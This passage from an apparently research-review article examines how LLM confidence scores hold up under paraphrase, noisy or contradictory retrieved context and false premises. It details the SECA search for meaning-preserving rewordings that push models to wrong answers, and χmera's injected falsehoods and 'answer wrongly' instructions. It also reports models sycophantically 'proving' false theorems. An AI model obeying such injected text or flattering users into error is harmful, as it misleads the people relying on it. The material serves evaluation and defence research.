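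Because the measure ignores correctness, it also gives high scores to changes in the wrong direction. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 3.3 70B stated 100% confidence in the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% in the right one, "concave". Its sensitivity on that question was still 1.00, the maximum score.

### An estimator that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues compared four simulated scores, one of which depends only on how hard the question is. Their simulation has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has its own probability $q$ that an answer to it is right, and the values of $q$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

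| Simulated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if the answer is right, 0% if wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $q$, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% with probability $q$, otherwise 0% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The estimator that always reports $q$ is calibrated by construction, since a share $q$ of the answers that get confidence $q$ are right. Its AUROC is high because most right answers belong to easy questions and most wrong ones to hard questions. The values of $q$ have density $2(1-q)$ among wrong answers, and a randomly chosen right answer has a higher value than $q$ with probability $1 - q^2$, so

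$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2(1-q)(1-q^2)\,dq = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Such a score could still help a company decide which questions to send to a person.

Neither perfect stability nor some sensitivity is strong evidence that a confidence estimator is good. An estimator that reports 50% for everything is perfectly stable, and random guessing, which scores 0.18, shows some sensitivity.

### How real methods score

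Xia and colleagues tested 10 confidence methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. They took 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of short factual questions and worded the instruction to answer in ten ways. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers had the same meaning. They left out consistency-based confidence because their measures already require several answers per question. The table gives averages over models for six of the methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

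| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

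Most methods are robust and stable, but their scores barely change when the meaning of the answer does. The probe at the end of the question uses the model's hidden state before the model has written anything, so its sensitivity is zero, like that of the simulated estimator that ignores the answer. It still had the best average rank over all the measures and question sets, which is a reason to distrust overall rankings of confidence methods.

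Part of the apparent robustness comes from compressed scores. The second row uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert token scores into calibrated probabilities. The rescaled scores keep their order but lie closer together, which raises robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and cuts sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.05. A method can therefore gain robustness without getting better information from the model.

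P(True) and the probe at the end of the answer were more sensitive when one of the two groups of answers was right and the other wrong. Averaged over the four question sets, the sensitivity of P(True) was 0.35 in those cases and 0.23 when both groups were right or both wrong. For verbal confidence the figures were 0.089 and 0.084, so the stated number changed by almost the same amount whether or not the two groups differed in correctness.

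The robustness scores also exclude some of the most important cases, those in which a new instruction changes the answer. They include only the instructions that led to the default answer, which on average were 88% of the instructions on TriviaQA but only 64% on PopQA, a set with many obscure facts.

On a single question, a model's stated confidence could change completely between instructions even when its answer did not. When asked for the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but it stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five.

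### Rewording the request for confidence

Rewording the instruction to answer is an easy test of verbal confidence, because the answer usually stays the same and the model then rates it from nearly the same text. Xia and colleagues therefore also varied the request for confidence. Their seven versions used three numerical scales, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and a list of 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", which they presented in two ways.

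Rewording the instruction to answer gave an average robustness of 0.986, and rewording the request for confidence gave 0.913. Under the formula, these scores correspond to typical spreads of 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points. The phrases caused more disagreement than the changes of scale or vocabulary, especially in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some of that disagreement comes from converting the phrases to numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 95%, so a model that picks this phrase and also writes "100%" appears inconsistent by 5 points.

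Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, ran a similar test on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions and asked again for its confidence in each answer, using two new prompts. In one, they paraphrased the original request. In the other, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1.

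| Model | New request | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | paraphrase | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | reversed | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | paraphrase | 5.3 points | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reversed | 6.6 points | 6.1% |

A system that shows only answers above 80% would therefore have treated between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers differently because of wording. Some of the change for Claude may be sampling noise, since Meyer and colleagues could not set its temperature (which controls how random its output is) and did not repeat the original request as a control. With the paraphrase, DeepSeek Flash's AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 and Claude's fell from 0.959 to 0.927. Neither change means much, because DeepSeek Flash gave only nine wrong answers and Claude only eight.

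Other experiments suggest that wording has little effect. *I-CALM* (2026) tested four paraphrased prompts on GPT-4o mini and found overlapping confidence intervals for the Brier score and only slight variation in ECE. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two requests for confidence on 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

These findings are compatible with the threshold crossings. As with typos, averages such as the Brier score and ECE can hide changes on individual answers. A correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 means that confidence under one wording accounts for 71% to 77% of the variation under the other, so individual scores can still move considerably. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly use a few round values, so a small change of judgement can appear as a jump of 5 or 10 points. If the threshold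 lies next to one of these values, many answers can cross it together.

### Rewording the question

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model about 1,500 facts, phrasing each question in two ways, and measured three kinds of confidence. Agreement among 16 sampled answers differed by an average of 16.3 points between the two phrasings, compared with only about 2.5 points for verbal confidence and for P(True).

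Verbal confidence and P(True) were close to 100% for almost everything, so they had little room to change, and the smaller figure is not evidence that they are better signals. Sample agreement was the least robust of the three signals but by far the most informative, with an AUROC of 0.83 on a separate set of hard factual questions, against 0.56 for verbal confidence and 0.60 for P(True).

The larger figure probably overstates the effect of wording. Agreement is estimated from only 16 samples, so two batches for the same phrasing would also differ. If the true rate of agreement is 50%, the average difference between two such batches is about 14 points, and at 80% it is about 11. Many questions have rates nearer 0% or 100%, where the noise is smaller, so some real effect of wording is likely. Its size is unclear without a comparison of two batches from one phrasing.

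Confidence can also change when accuracy does not. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven models whether original and paraphrased sentences from medical abstracts stated a causal relationship. Each model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 1.3 points. But the entropy of the answer probabilities differed significantly in the Pythia and Dolly models, and the Pythia models were less certain about the paraphrases. These are small, old models that performed near chance, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

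Some methods estimate confidence from how a model's answers differ across several paraphrases, while consistency training such as RoParQ is intended to remove these differences.

### Searching for the worst paraphrase

Testing a model on ordinary paraphrases reveals little about how it will respond to the most harmful one. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for fluent rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model choose a wrong answer. In one example, their search turned "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" into "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The model answered 8 and made up a calculation to justify it.

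The search is a constrained optimisation:

$$\max_x\ \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to } x \text{ being fluent and equivalent to } x_0$$

Here $x_0$ is the original question, $x$ is the reworded one, and $y^*$ is the wrong option that the model considers most likely. The search needs the probabilities of the options but no access to the model's internals. In each round, it goes through these steps:

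1. GPT-4.1 nano writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates, which also keeps the text fluent.
2. The software discards every rewording that does not raise the probability of the wrong option above the best value so far.
3. GPT-4.1 mini checks the remaining rewordings. Each question must imply the other, and the new one must add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer.
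4. The three most harmful candidates go into the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

The test set contained 347 multiple-choice exam questions on which every target model had originally given the right option the highest probability. An attack counted as a success if the model picked a wrong option and then gave a false or unfaithful explanation. The main measure is the share of questions with at least one success in 30 sampled answers. On a subset of the questions, the attack raised this rate from 48% to 80% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 64% to 81% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 10% to 37% for Qwen2.5 7B.

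The rates on the original questions show how lenient the measure is. When the model answers only once, the average success rate over the 16 exam subjects rises from 4% on the original questions to 23% on the reworded ones for the smaller Llama model, from 7% to 29% for the larger one, from about 0% to 17% for Qwen, and from about 0% to 18% for GPT-4o mini. These are still large losses for rewordings meant to preserve the meaning.

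Some of the rewordings changed the meaning of the question. Two people checked a sample of the automatic judgements. Of the rewordings that the checker had accepted as equivalent, one person rejected 23% and the other 32%. The search may make this worse, because a rewording that subtly changes the question is more likely to favour a wrong option. In one sequence, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" became "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?", which no longer asks for a wild plant.

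*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapted the search to free-form answers based on a supplied document. Its version for commercial models needs only their text output. The success rates of this version ran from 10% for GPT-5 chat on general questions to 70% for GPT-5 mini on a dataset whose documents are deliberately false. On that dataset, a model can fail by giving the true answer instead of the document's, so the 70% figure measures departures from the document more than factual errors. A later attack, *REALISTA*, addresses the limited range of rewordings that searches like SECA cover.

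### What SECA implies about confidence

SECA did not measure stated confidence, calibration or AUROC. The only related quantity it reports is the probability of the wrong option, which can grow many times over and still be small. For GPT-4o mini it grew by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, but a rise from 0.001% to 3%, for example, would be that large and still leave the right answer far more probable. For Llama 3.2 3B it grew only about sevenfold, yet the attack succeeded more often than on GPT-4o mini.

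The success rates are more informative, because Liang, Peng and colleagues sampled answers directly from the models' probabilities. With GPT-4o mini, a single answer fails 18% of the time. If the wrong option had an 18% probability on every question, the model would still favour the right answer with 82% confidence, and 99.7% of questions would fail at least once in 30 tries. If the model instead switched completely to the wrong answer on 18% of questions, its confidence would stay near 100%, and only those 18% would fail, however many answers it gave.

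GPT-4o mini's actual rate over 30 tries was about 28%, much closer to the complete switch. On questions it got wrong at least once, it answered wrongly about two-thirds of the time, so confidence measured by agreement among samples would often have been fairly high for the wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B failed at least once on about 80% of questions but answered those wrongly only about a quarter of the time. Its lower agreement would have given some warning, and a majority vote would often have recovered the right answer.

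## Irrelevant and contradictory context

Many systems add information to a prompt, whereas a paraphrase only rewords it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The retrieved text can supply a fact the model lacks, but the model's confidence can also rise when the text is irrelevant or supports a false answer.

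### How a passage can raise confidence without raising accuracy

A passage that names an answer usually raises the probability a model gives that answer, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a model gives 60% to the right answer, 30% to a wrong one and 10% to a third option, and each passage adds 3 to the log score of the answer it names.

| Passages in the prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer | Confidence |
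|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 60%, right |
| One true | 97% | 2% | 97%, right |
| One false | 9% | 90% | 90%, wrong |
| One true, one false | 66% | 33% | 66%, right |
| One true, two false | 9% | 91% | 91%, wrong |

A single false passage raises the model's confidence from 60% to 90% and makes its answer wrong. Confidence here depends on how strongly the passages favor one answer, so it reflects accuracy only if most of them are true.

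Text that names no answer would change nothing in this example, but it can affect real models. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort passages into four types and suggest that the mere presence of additional text makes models more certain.

| Type | What it contains | Example for "Who wrote Emma?" |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | evidence for the right answer | "Jane Austen published Emma in 1815." |
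| Related but insufficient | the same topic, without the answer | "Emma takes place in the fictional village of Highbury." |
| Irrelevant | an unrelated topic | "Sourdough bread rises slowly." |
| Contradicting | evidence for a wrong answer | "Charlotte Brontë wrote Emma in a single winter." |

How a model should respond is least clear when a passage contradicts it, because outside an experiment the passage may be right and the model's knowledge out of date.

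### Two noise passages beside a supporting one

Liu and colleagues tested how noise affects stated confidence when the prompt also includes a supporting passage that contains the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the noise passages, each about as long as the supporting passage. The models answered with either the supporting passage alone or that passage and two noise passages of the same type. They reasoned step by step and stated a confidence from 0% to 100%.

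The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Bamboogle, a small set of questions that take several steps to answer.

Two contradicting passages raised the average ECE by 31.6 percentage points for Llama and 35.1 for the DeepSeek model, while mean confidence hardly changed, so the rise must come mostly from lost accuracy. AUROC fell by 9.1 points for Llama and 16.1 for the DeepSeek model. The paper prints the ECE increases as percentages, but its tables show the ECE going from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, so they are percentage points.

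In one example, the question was which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The supporting passage gave the right answer, Rigel VII, and two false passages gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama's response mentioned the conflict but still gave Omicron Persei 8 as the answer, with 80% confidence.

Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. They increased ECE only moderately but lowered AUROC by 8.6 points for Llama and 15.7 for the DeepSeek model. Related passages also raised confidence, and they lowered AUROC by 4.6 points for Llama and 10.7 for the DeepSeek model.

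In a further test on four question sets, the supporting passage came first, second or third. The table shows the results averaged across all sets and positions.

| Passages | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Plus two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
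| Plus two contradicting | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With contradicting passages, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Irrelevant passages also clearly weakened the ranking, but they barely raised the DeepSeek model's ECE. On Natural Questions and Bamboogle alone, irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by about 13 points for Llama and about 10 for the DeepSeek model, so the main comparison is weak evidence that the DeepSeek model is more vulnerable. Bamboogle has only 150 questions, and its 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points.

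The design also makes the contradiction unusually strong, because false passages outnumber the true one by two to one. On yes/no questions, both false passages support the same wrong answer. A careful reader with no other information might also side with the majority, but should be less sure than before. Llama's AUROC on the yes/no set was as low as 0.29, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones.

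When the supporting passage was removed, contradicting passages left Llama much worse calibrated than unhelpful ones did. Its ECE was 0.78 with only contradicting passages, compared with 0.26 with only related passages and 0.27 with only irrelevant ones. AUROC in the latter two conditions was 0.69 and 0.74, about as high as with the supporting passage alone or higher. A plausible reason is that the model then gets right mostly the questions it can answer without the passages, and its confidence partly reflects whether it can.

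### Calibration with real search results

Liu and colleagues also gave four models the top three passages from Wikipedia searches. They ran the searches with BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever, which compares vectors that represent meaning. When the models reasoned step by step, their average expected calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. The error was much lower on yes/no questions (0.17 to 0.27) than on Bamboogle (0.57 to 0.76).

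Noisy passages only partly explain the poor calibration, because the same models were even worse calibrated without search. The table gives the average ECE over the four question sets.

| Model | No search, direct answer | BM25, direct answer | Contriever, direct answer | BM25, step by step | Contriever, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
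| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Adding search results to a direct question lowered these models' average ECE by 6 to 16 points, far less than a supporting passage alone would have. The real search results probably often lacked the answer.

### One true document against one false one

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested a more balanced conflict with 920 yes/no health questions, each with two web pages that support opposite answers. Six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters answered without writing any reasoning. Each model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. The table gives averages over the models.

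| Documents | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.67 |
| True only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| True, then false | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.75 |
| False, then true | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.65 |
| False only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.48 |

Confidence fell when the documents conflicted, but by less than accuracy did. Adding the false document after the true one lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and mean confidence by 4.8, so overconfidence rose by 4.3 points. When the false document came first, accuracy fell by 20.2 points and mean confidence by 6.0, so overconfidence rose by 14.2 points. Reversing the order of the same two documents changed between 11% and 25% of a model's answers.

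All six models were more accurate when the true document came first. But in the position test by Liu and colleagues, both models had a lower ECE when the supporting passage came last, after the two contradicting ones, so no single order is reliable for every model and prompt.

Two of the six models, Qwen3.5 9B and the medically adapted Meditron3 8B, were well calibrated when given both conflicting documents, with an ECE below 0.05 in either order. With only the false document, their ECE rose to 0.44 and 0.32, respectively.

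A confidence threshold gives little protection when the prompt contains only a false document. On such prompts, models that answered only the quarter of questions on which they were most confident were 2.1 points less accurate than when they answered every question. Han and colleagues then trained a detector to predict confident errors from the model's probabilities and vectors that represented the question and documents. Combining the detector with confidence raised accuracy on the selected quarter by 33.4 points. But they had trained the detector on examples with the same arrangement of documents. When they trained it on other arrangements, its AUROC on false-only prompts was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Developers would therefore need to know in advance what kind of bad evidence to expect.

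### Misleading context on its own

A model given only a false passage can stay as certain as before or become more certain. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three open models 3,000 questions with no context, correct context or misleading context. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the misleading text. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition, so the researchers could find questions it answered correctly more than 60% of the time without context but less than 40% of the time with misleading context.

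They measured uncertainty from logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the $k$-th highest logit at one position in the answer, and $K$ is how many of the highest logits the formula includes. Higher logits mean lower uncertainty. The main results use the average over the ten most certain tokens of each answer.

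Uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models on questions where their answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B, while uncertainty was more stable in OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. Correct context also reduced uncertainty on questions where answers went from mostly wrong to mostly right, so a drop in uncertainty could not be used to tell whether the context had helped or harmed.

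This measure can change even when token probabilities stay the same. If two options have logits of 20 and 18, the top option has a probability of 88%, and the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.050. If both logits rise by 10, the probability is still 88%, but the uncertainty falls to 0.033. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models assigned higher probabilities to their wrong answers.

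When the researchers supplied context, their prompt also told the models to use only the supplied sources and to say so if these were not enough. A model that repeated a false source was following that instruction and could reasonably be sure of what the source said, which is different from being confident that the answer is true. The prompt without context had no such instruction and did not ask for a citation, so some of the difference in uncertainty may come from the form of the answer.

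### Injected facts and instructions in χmera

Other results seem to show the opposite. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, concluded that successful attacks leave models more uncertain, so uncertainty could warn users. Their attack framework, χmera, imitates an intermediary, such as a malicious browser extension, that edits a question on its way to the model. It makes one of three edits:

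- It adds an instruction to give a wrong answer.
- It puts a false statement before the question. For a question about who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position, it might add that Marie Curie won the prize in physiology. The right answer is Barbara McClintock.
- It puts an unrelated statement, taken from another question, before the question.

The researchers tested seven models, each only on questions it had answered correctly without an attack. The table shows results for four of them on Natural Questions. Each cell after the original probability gives accuracy, followed by the average probability of the answer's tokens.

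| Model | Original probability | False statement | Unrelated statement | Instruction to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 42.4%, 0.89 | 74.4%, 0.87 | 46.9%, 0.69 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.88 | 53.6%, 0.87 | 78.5%, 0.81 | 56.7%, 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.93 | 29.8%, 0.92 | 55.0%, 0.90 | 13.1%, 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.91 | 29.1%, 0.92 | 65.6%, 0.87 | 43.9%, 0.76 |

Most of the added uncertainty came from the instruction to be wrong. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that follows the instruction has to spread its probability over several candidates. Its uncertainty is about which wrong answer to give, so it doesn't show that the model has detected an attack.

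A false statement names one wrong answer, so the model doesn't have to choose among several. With false statements added, Phi-3.5 mini answered only 29% of the questions correctly, but its average token probability was 0.92, slightly higher than without the attack. For injected falsehoods, the χmera results therefore largely agree with those of Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o was less affected, answering 75% to 93% of questions correctly, depending on the question set.

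Uncertainty still contained some information about attacks. Among attacked questions, wrong answers were on average more uncertain than right ones. Fastowski and colleagues also trained classifiers on three measures: entropy, average token probability and perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric-mean token probability. Averaged over the models, the classifiers separated attacked from unattacked questions with an AUROC of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for false statements and 0.89 for unrelated ones. The score for false statements is surprisingly high given how little the averages changed, so the classifiers probably used the spread of the values or combinations of measures. Each classifier was trained to detect one attack, and a single classifier for all three did worse.

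### Distractors in reasoning models

Noise also affects larger models that reason at length. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench in *Lost in the Noise* from 11 datasets that cover document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each of its 2,766 problems appears in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives overall scores for five models. All were released in 2025, so newer models may do better.

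| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The largest drop, 81% for the smallest DeepSeek model, depends heavily on the kind of average used. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls from 48 to 27, a drop of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean.

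The loss of accuracy also varies greatly between tasks. Hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. Misleading text seems to reduce accuracy most when the model has to find the answer in documents.

Besides measuring performance with NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues tested the models' uncertainty. They added up to ten hard-negative distractors to a question and averaged the ten highest token entropies in the output. This average rose steadily with the number of distractors, so the models became less certain.

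Entropy alone cannot show whether confidence fell as far as accuracy. Part of the rise in entropy could come from longer outputs, since models wrote more reasoning when a distractor was more similar to the question. The ten highest token entropies in a long output tend to be higher than those in a short one, even if the model is no less certain about the typical token.

### Why the results differ

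The experiments used different confidence signals, added different kinds of text and did not all include a true passage.

| Study | Signal | Added text | True passage present | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | stated number | two false passages | yes | almost none |
| Liu and colleagues | stated number | two irrelevant passages | yes | rose |
| Han and colleagues | answer probability | one false document | yes | fell by 5 to 6 points |
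| Zhou and colleagues | logits | misleading passage | no | none, or rose |
| Fastowski and colleagues | token probability | false statement | no | almost none |
| Fastowski and colleagues | token probability | unrelated statement | no | usually fell slightly |
| Fastowski and colleagues | token probability | instruction to be wrong | no | fell sharply |

The effect of added text on a model's confidence depends in large part on whether the text names an answer. A false statement makes a different answer the most probable one, so the probability of the top answer can stay high. An instruction to answer incorrectly rules out an answer without supplying a replacement.

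A true passage in the context keeps the right answer competing with the false one. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that confidence fell when the context had one document supporting each side. Liu and colleagues also included a true passage, but alongside two false ones, and they measured the confidence that models stated, which often changes little even when the answer changes in meaning.

The conflicting results on irrelevant text are harder to reconcile. Irrelevant text raised stated confidence but usually lowered token probability. The results may differ because the experiments measured different signals, or because only the experiment on stated confidence included a supporting passage. Measuring both signals on the same answers would separate these explanations.

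### When distractors improve calibration

In one experiment, distractors reduced ECE by as much as 92%. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a set that models find difficult, first without options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones in random order. The distractors were therefore answer options, not passages. With options, a model only has to choose the answer rather than recall it, and guessing alone would be right 25% of the time.

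| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 81% |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum, a rough estimate of confidence here, hardly changed. Calibration improved because the task became easier, so accuracy rose closer to confidence, which had been far too high. With contradicting passages, calibration worsened because accuracy fell while confidence stayed about the same.

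The result therefore isn't evidence that adding misleading text makes confidence more reliable. Testing the effect of the wrong options alone would require comparing prompts with and without them, with the right answer included in both.

Chhikara also concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction, because wrong options made up a larger share of their changed answers. But the options turned a smaller share of GPT-4o's right answers into wrong ones, about 9% (137 of about 1,520), compared with 30% (109 of about 366) for GPT-4o mini.

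## False premises, user suggestions and pressure

Users can influence a model's confidence as directly as documents do, by asking questions that rest on a mistake, proposing answers, expressing doubt or asking for more detail. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with a user who is wrong. It can be reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards a user's opinion, because that opinion may be evidence.

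### How far confidence should move

Suppose a model has said that the capital of Australia is Canberra, or is about to.

| What the user does | Example | What confidence should do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes something false | "When did Sydney stop being the capital?" | be near zero for any answer that accepts the assumption |
| Proposes a wrong answer | "I think it's Sydney." | fall by an amount that depends on how reliable the user is |
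| Expresses doubt | "Are you sure?" | fall slightly, if users doubt wrong answers more often than right ones |
| Asks a neutral follow-up | "Can you explain in more detail?" | stay the same, unless the explanation exposes an error |

Bayes' rule gives the right size for the second case. On a two-option question, let $p$ be the model's confidence in A and $r$ the share of such questions on which the user is right. If the user says B, the odds become

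$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{user says } B)}{P(B \mid \text{user says } B)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

A model that is 80% sure of A has odds of 4 to 1. If a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the odds fall to $4 \times 0.4/0.6 = 2.67$ to 1, or 73% confidence.

| How often the user is right | Confidence in A, starting from 80% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 63% |
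| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

A fall to 30% would be warranted only if the user were right about 90% of the time. The model should switch to B only if the user's reliability $r$ is greater than the model's own confidence $p$. The calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

The same calculation applies when users express doubt. If they ask "Are you sure?" after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the odds that the answer is right become $4 \times 20/30 = 2.67$ to 1, and confidence again falls to 73%. If they ask equally often after right and wrong answers, confidence should not change.

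### Questions that assume something false

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) is an August 2026 audit of the language model that Apple provides to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. The researchers asked it 110 questions with a false assumption, such as a request for a property of something that does not exist. The model declined to answer or challenged the assumption in 30.9% of cases. In the other 69.1%, it invented an answer and stated a confidence of at least 80%.

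The model either refused a false-premise question or invented an answer with at least 80% confidence, so a threshold of 80% would have caught none of the invented answers. It refused only one (0.7%) of the 150 control questions that did have answers, so its refusals on the false-premise questions were not due to general caution.

Three open models of similar size invented confident answers less often than Apple's model. Gemma 3 4B did so 26.4% of the time, Llama 3.2 3B 12.7% and Ministral 3B 7.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the open models ran on remote servers, while Apple's model had to fill in a fixed answer format. The grading program also looked for set phrases, so it may have missed some unusually worded corrections.

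Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on ordinary factual questions, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones there either (AUROC 0.47). Agreement among five sampled answers separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions. When Pandey and colleagues withheld every answer on which the samples disagreed, confident invention fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires several runs per question and leaves some questions unanswered.

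A false premise can be much harder to spot in mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements, which a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked. They then asked ten models to prove these statements. The rate at which models produced a "proof" ranged from 29% for GPT-5 to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics, so these rates are probably out of date.

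The researchers also asked five of the models how confident they were in their solutions. They compared confidence in sycophantic solutions, where the model "proved" the false statement, with confidence in sound ones, where the model detected or corrected it.

| Model | Which solutions had higher stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 4B | sycophantic |
| o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 | sound |
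| gpt-oss 120B | neither |

The best AUROC for telling sound and sycophantic solutions apart was 0.75, and reaching it requires knowing which of the two a particular model is more confident in. Rejecting low-confidence solutions from the Qwen models would remove mostly sound ones. When Petrov and colleagues instead drew 16 solutions from Qwen3 235B and kept the one with the lowest stated confidence, sycophancy fell by 6.4 points. The same method made little difference for Qwen3 4B.

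### Users who propose a wrong answer

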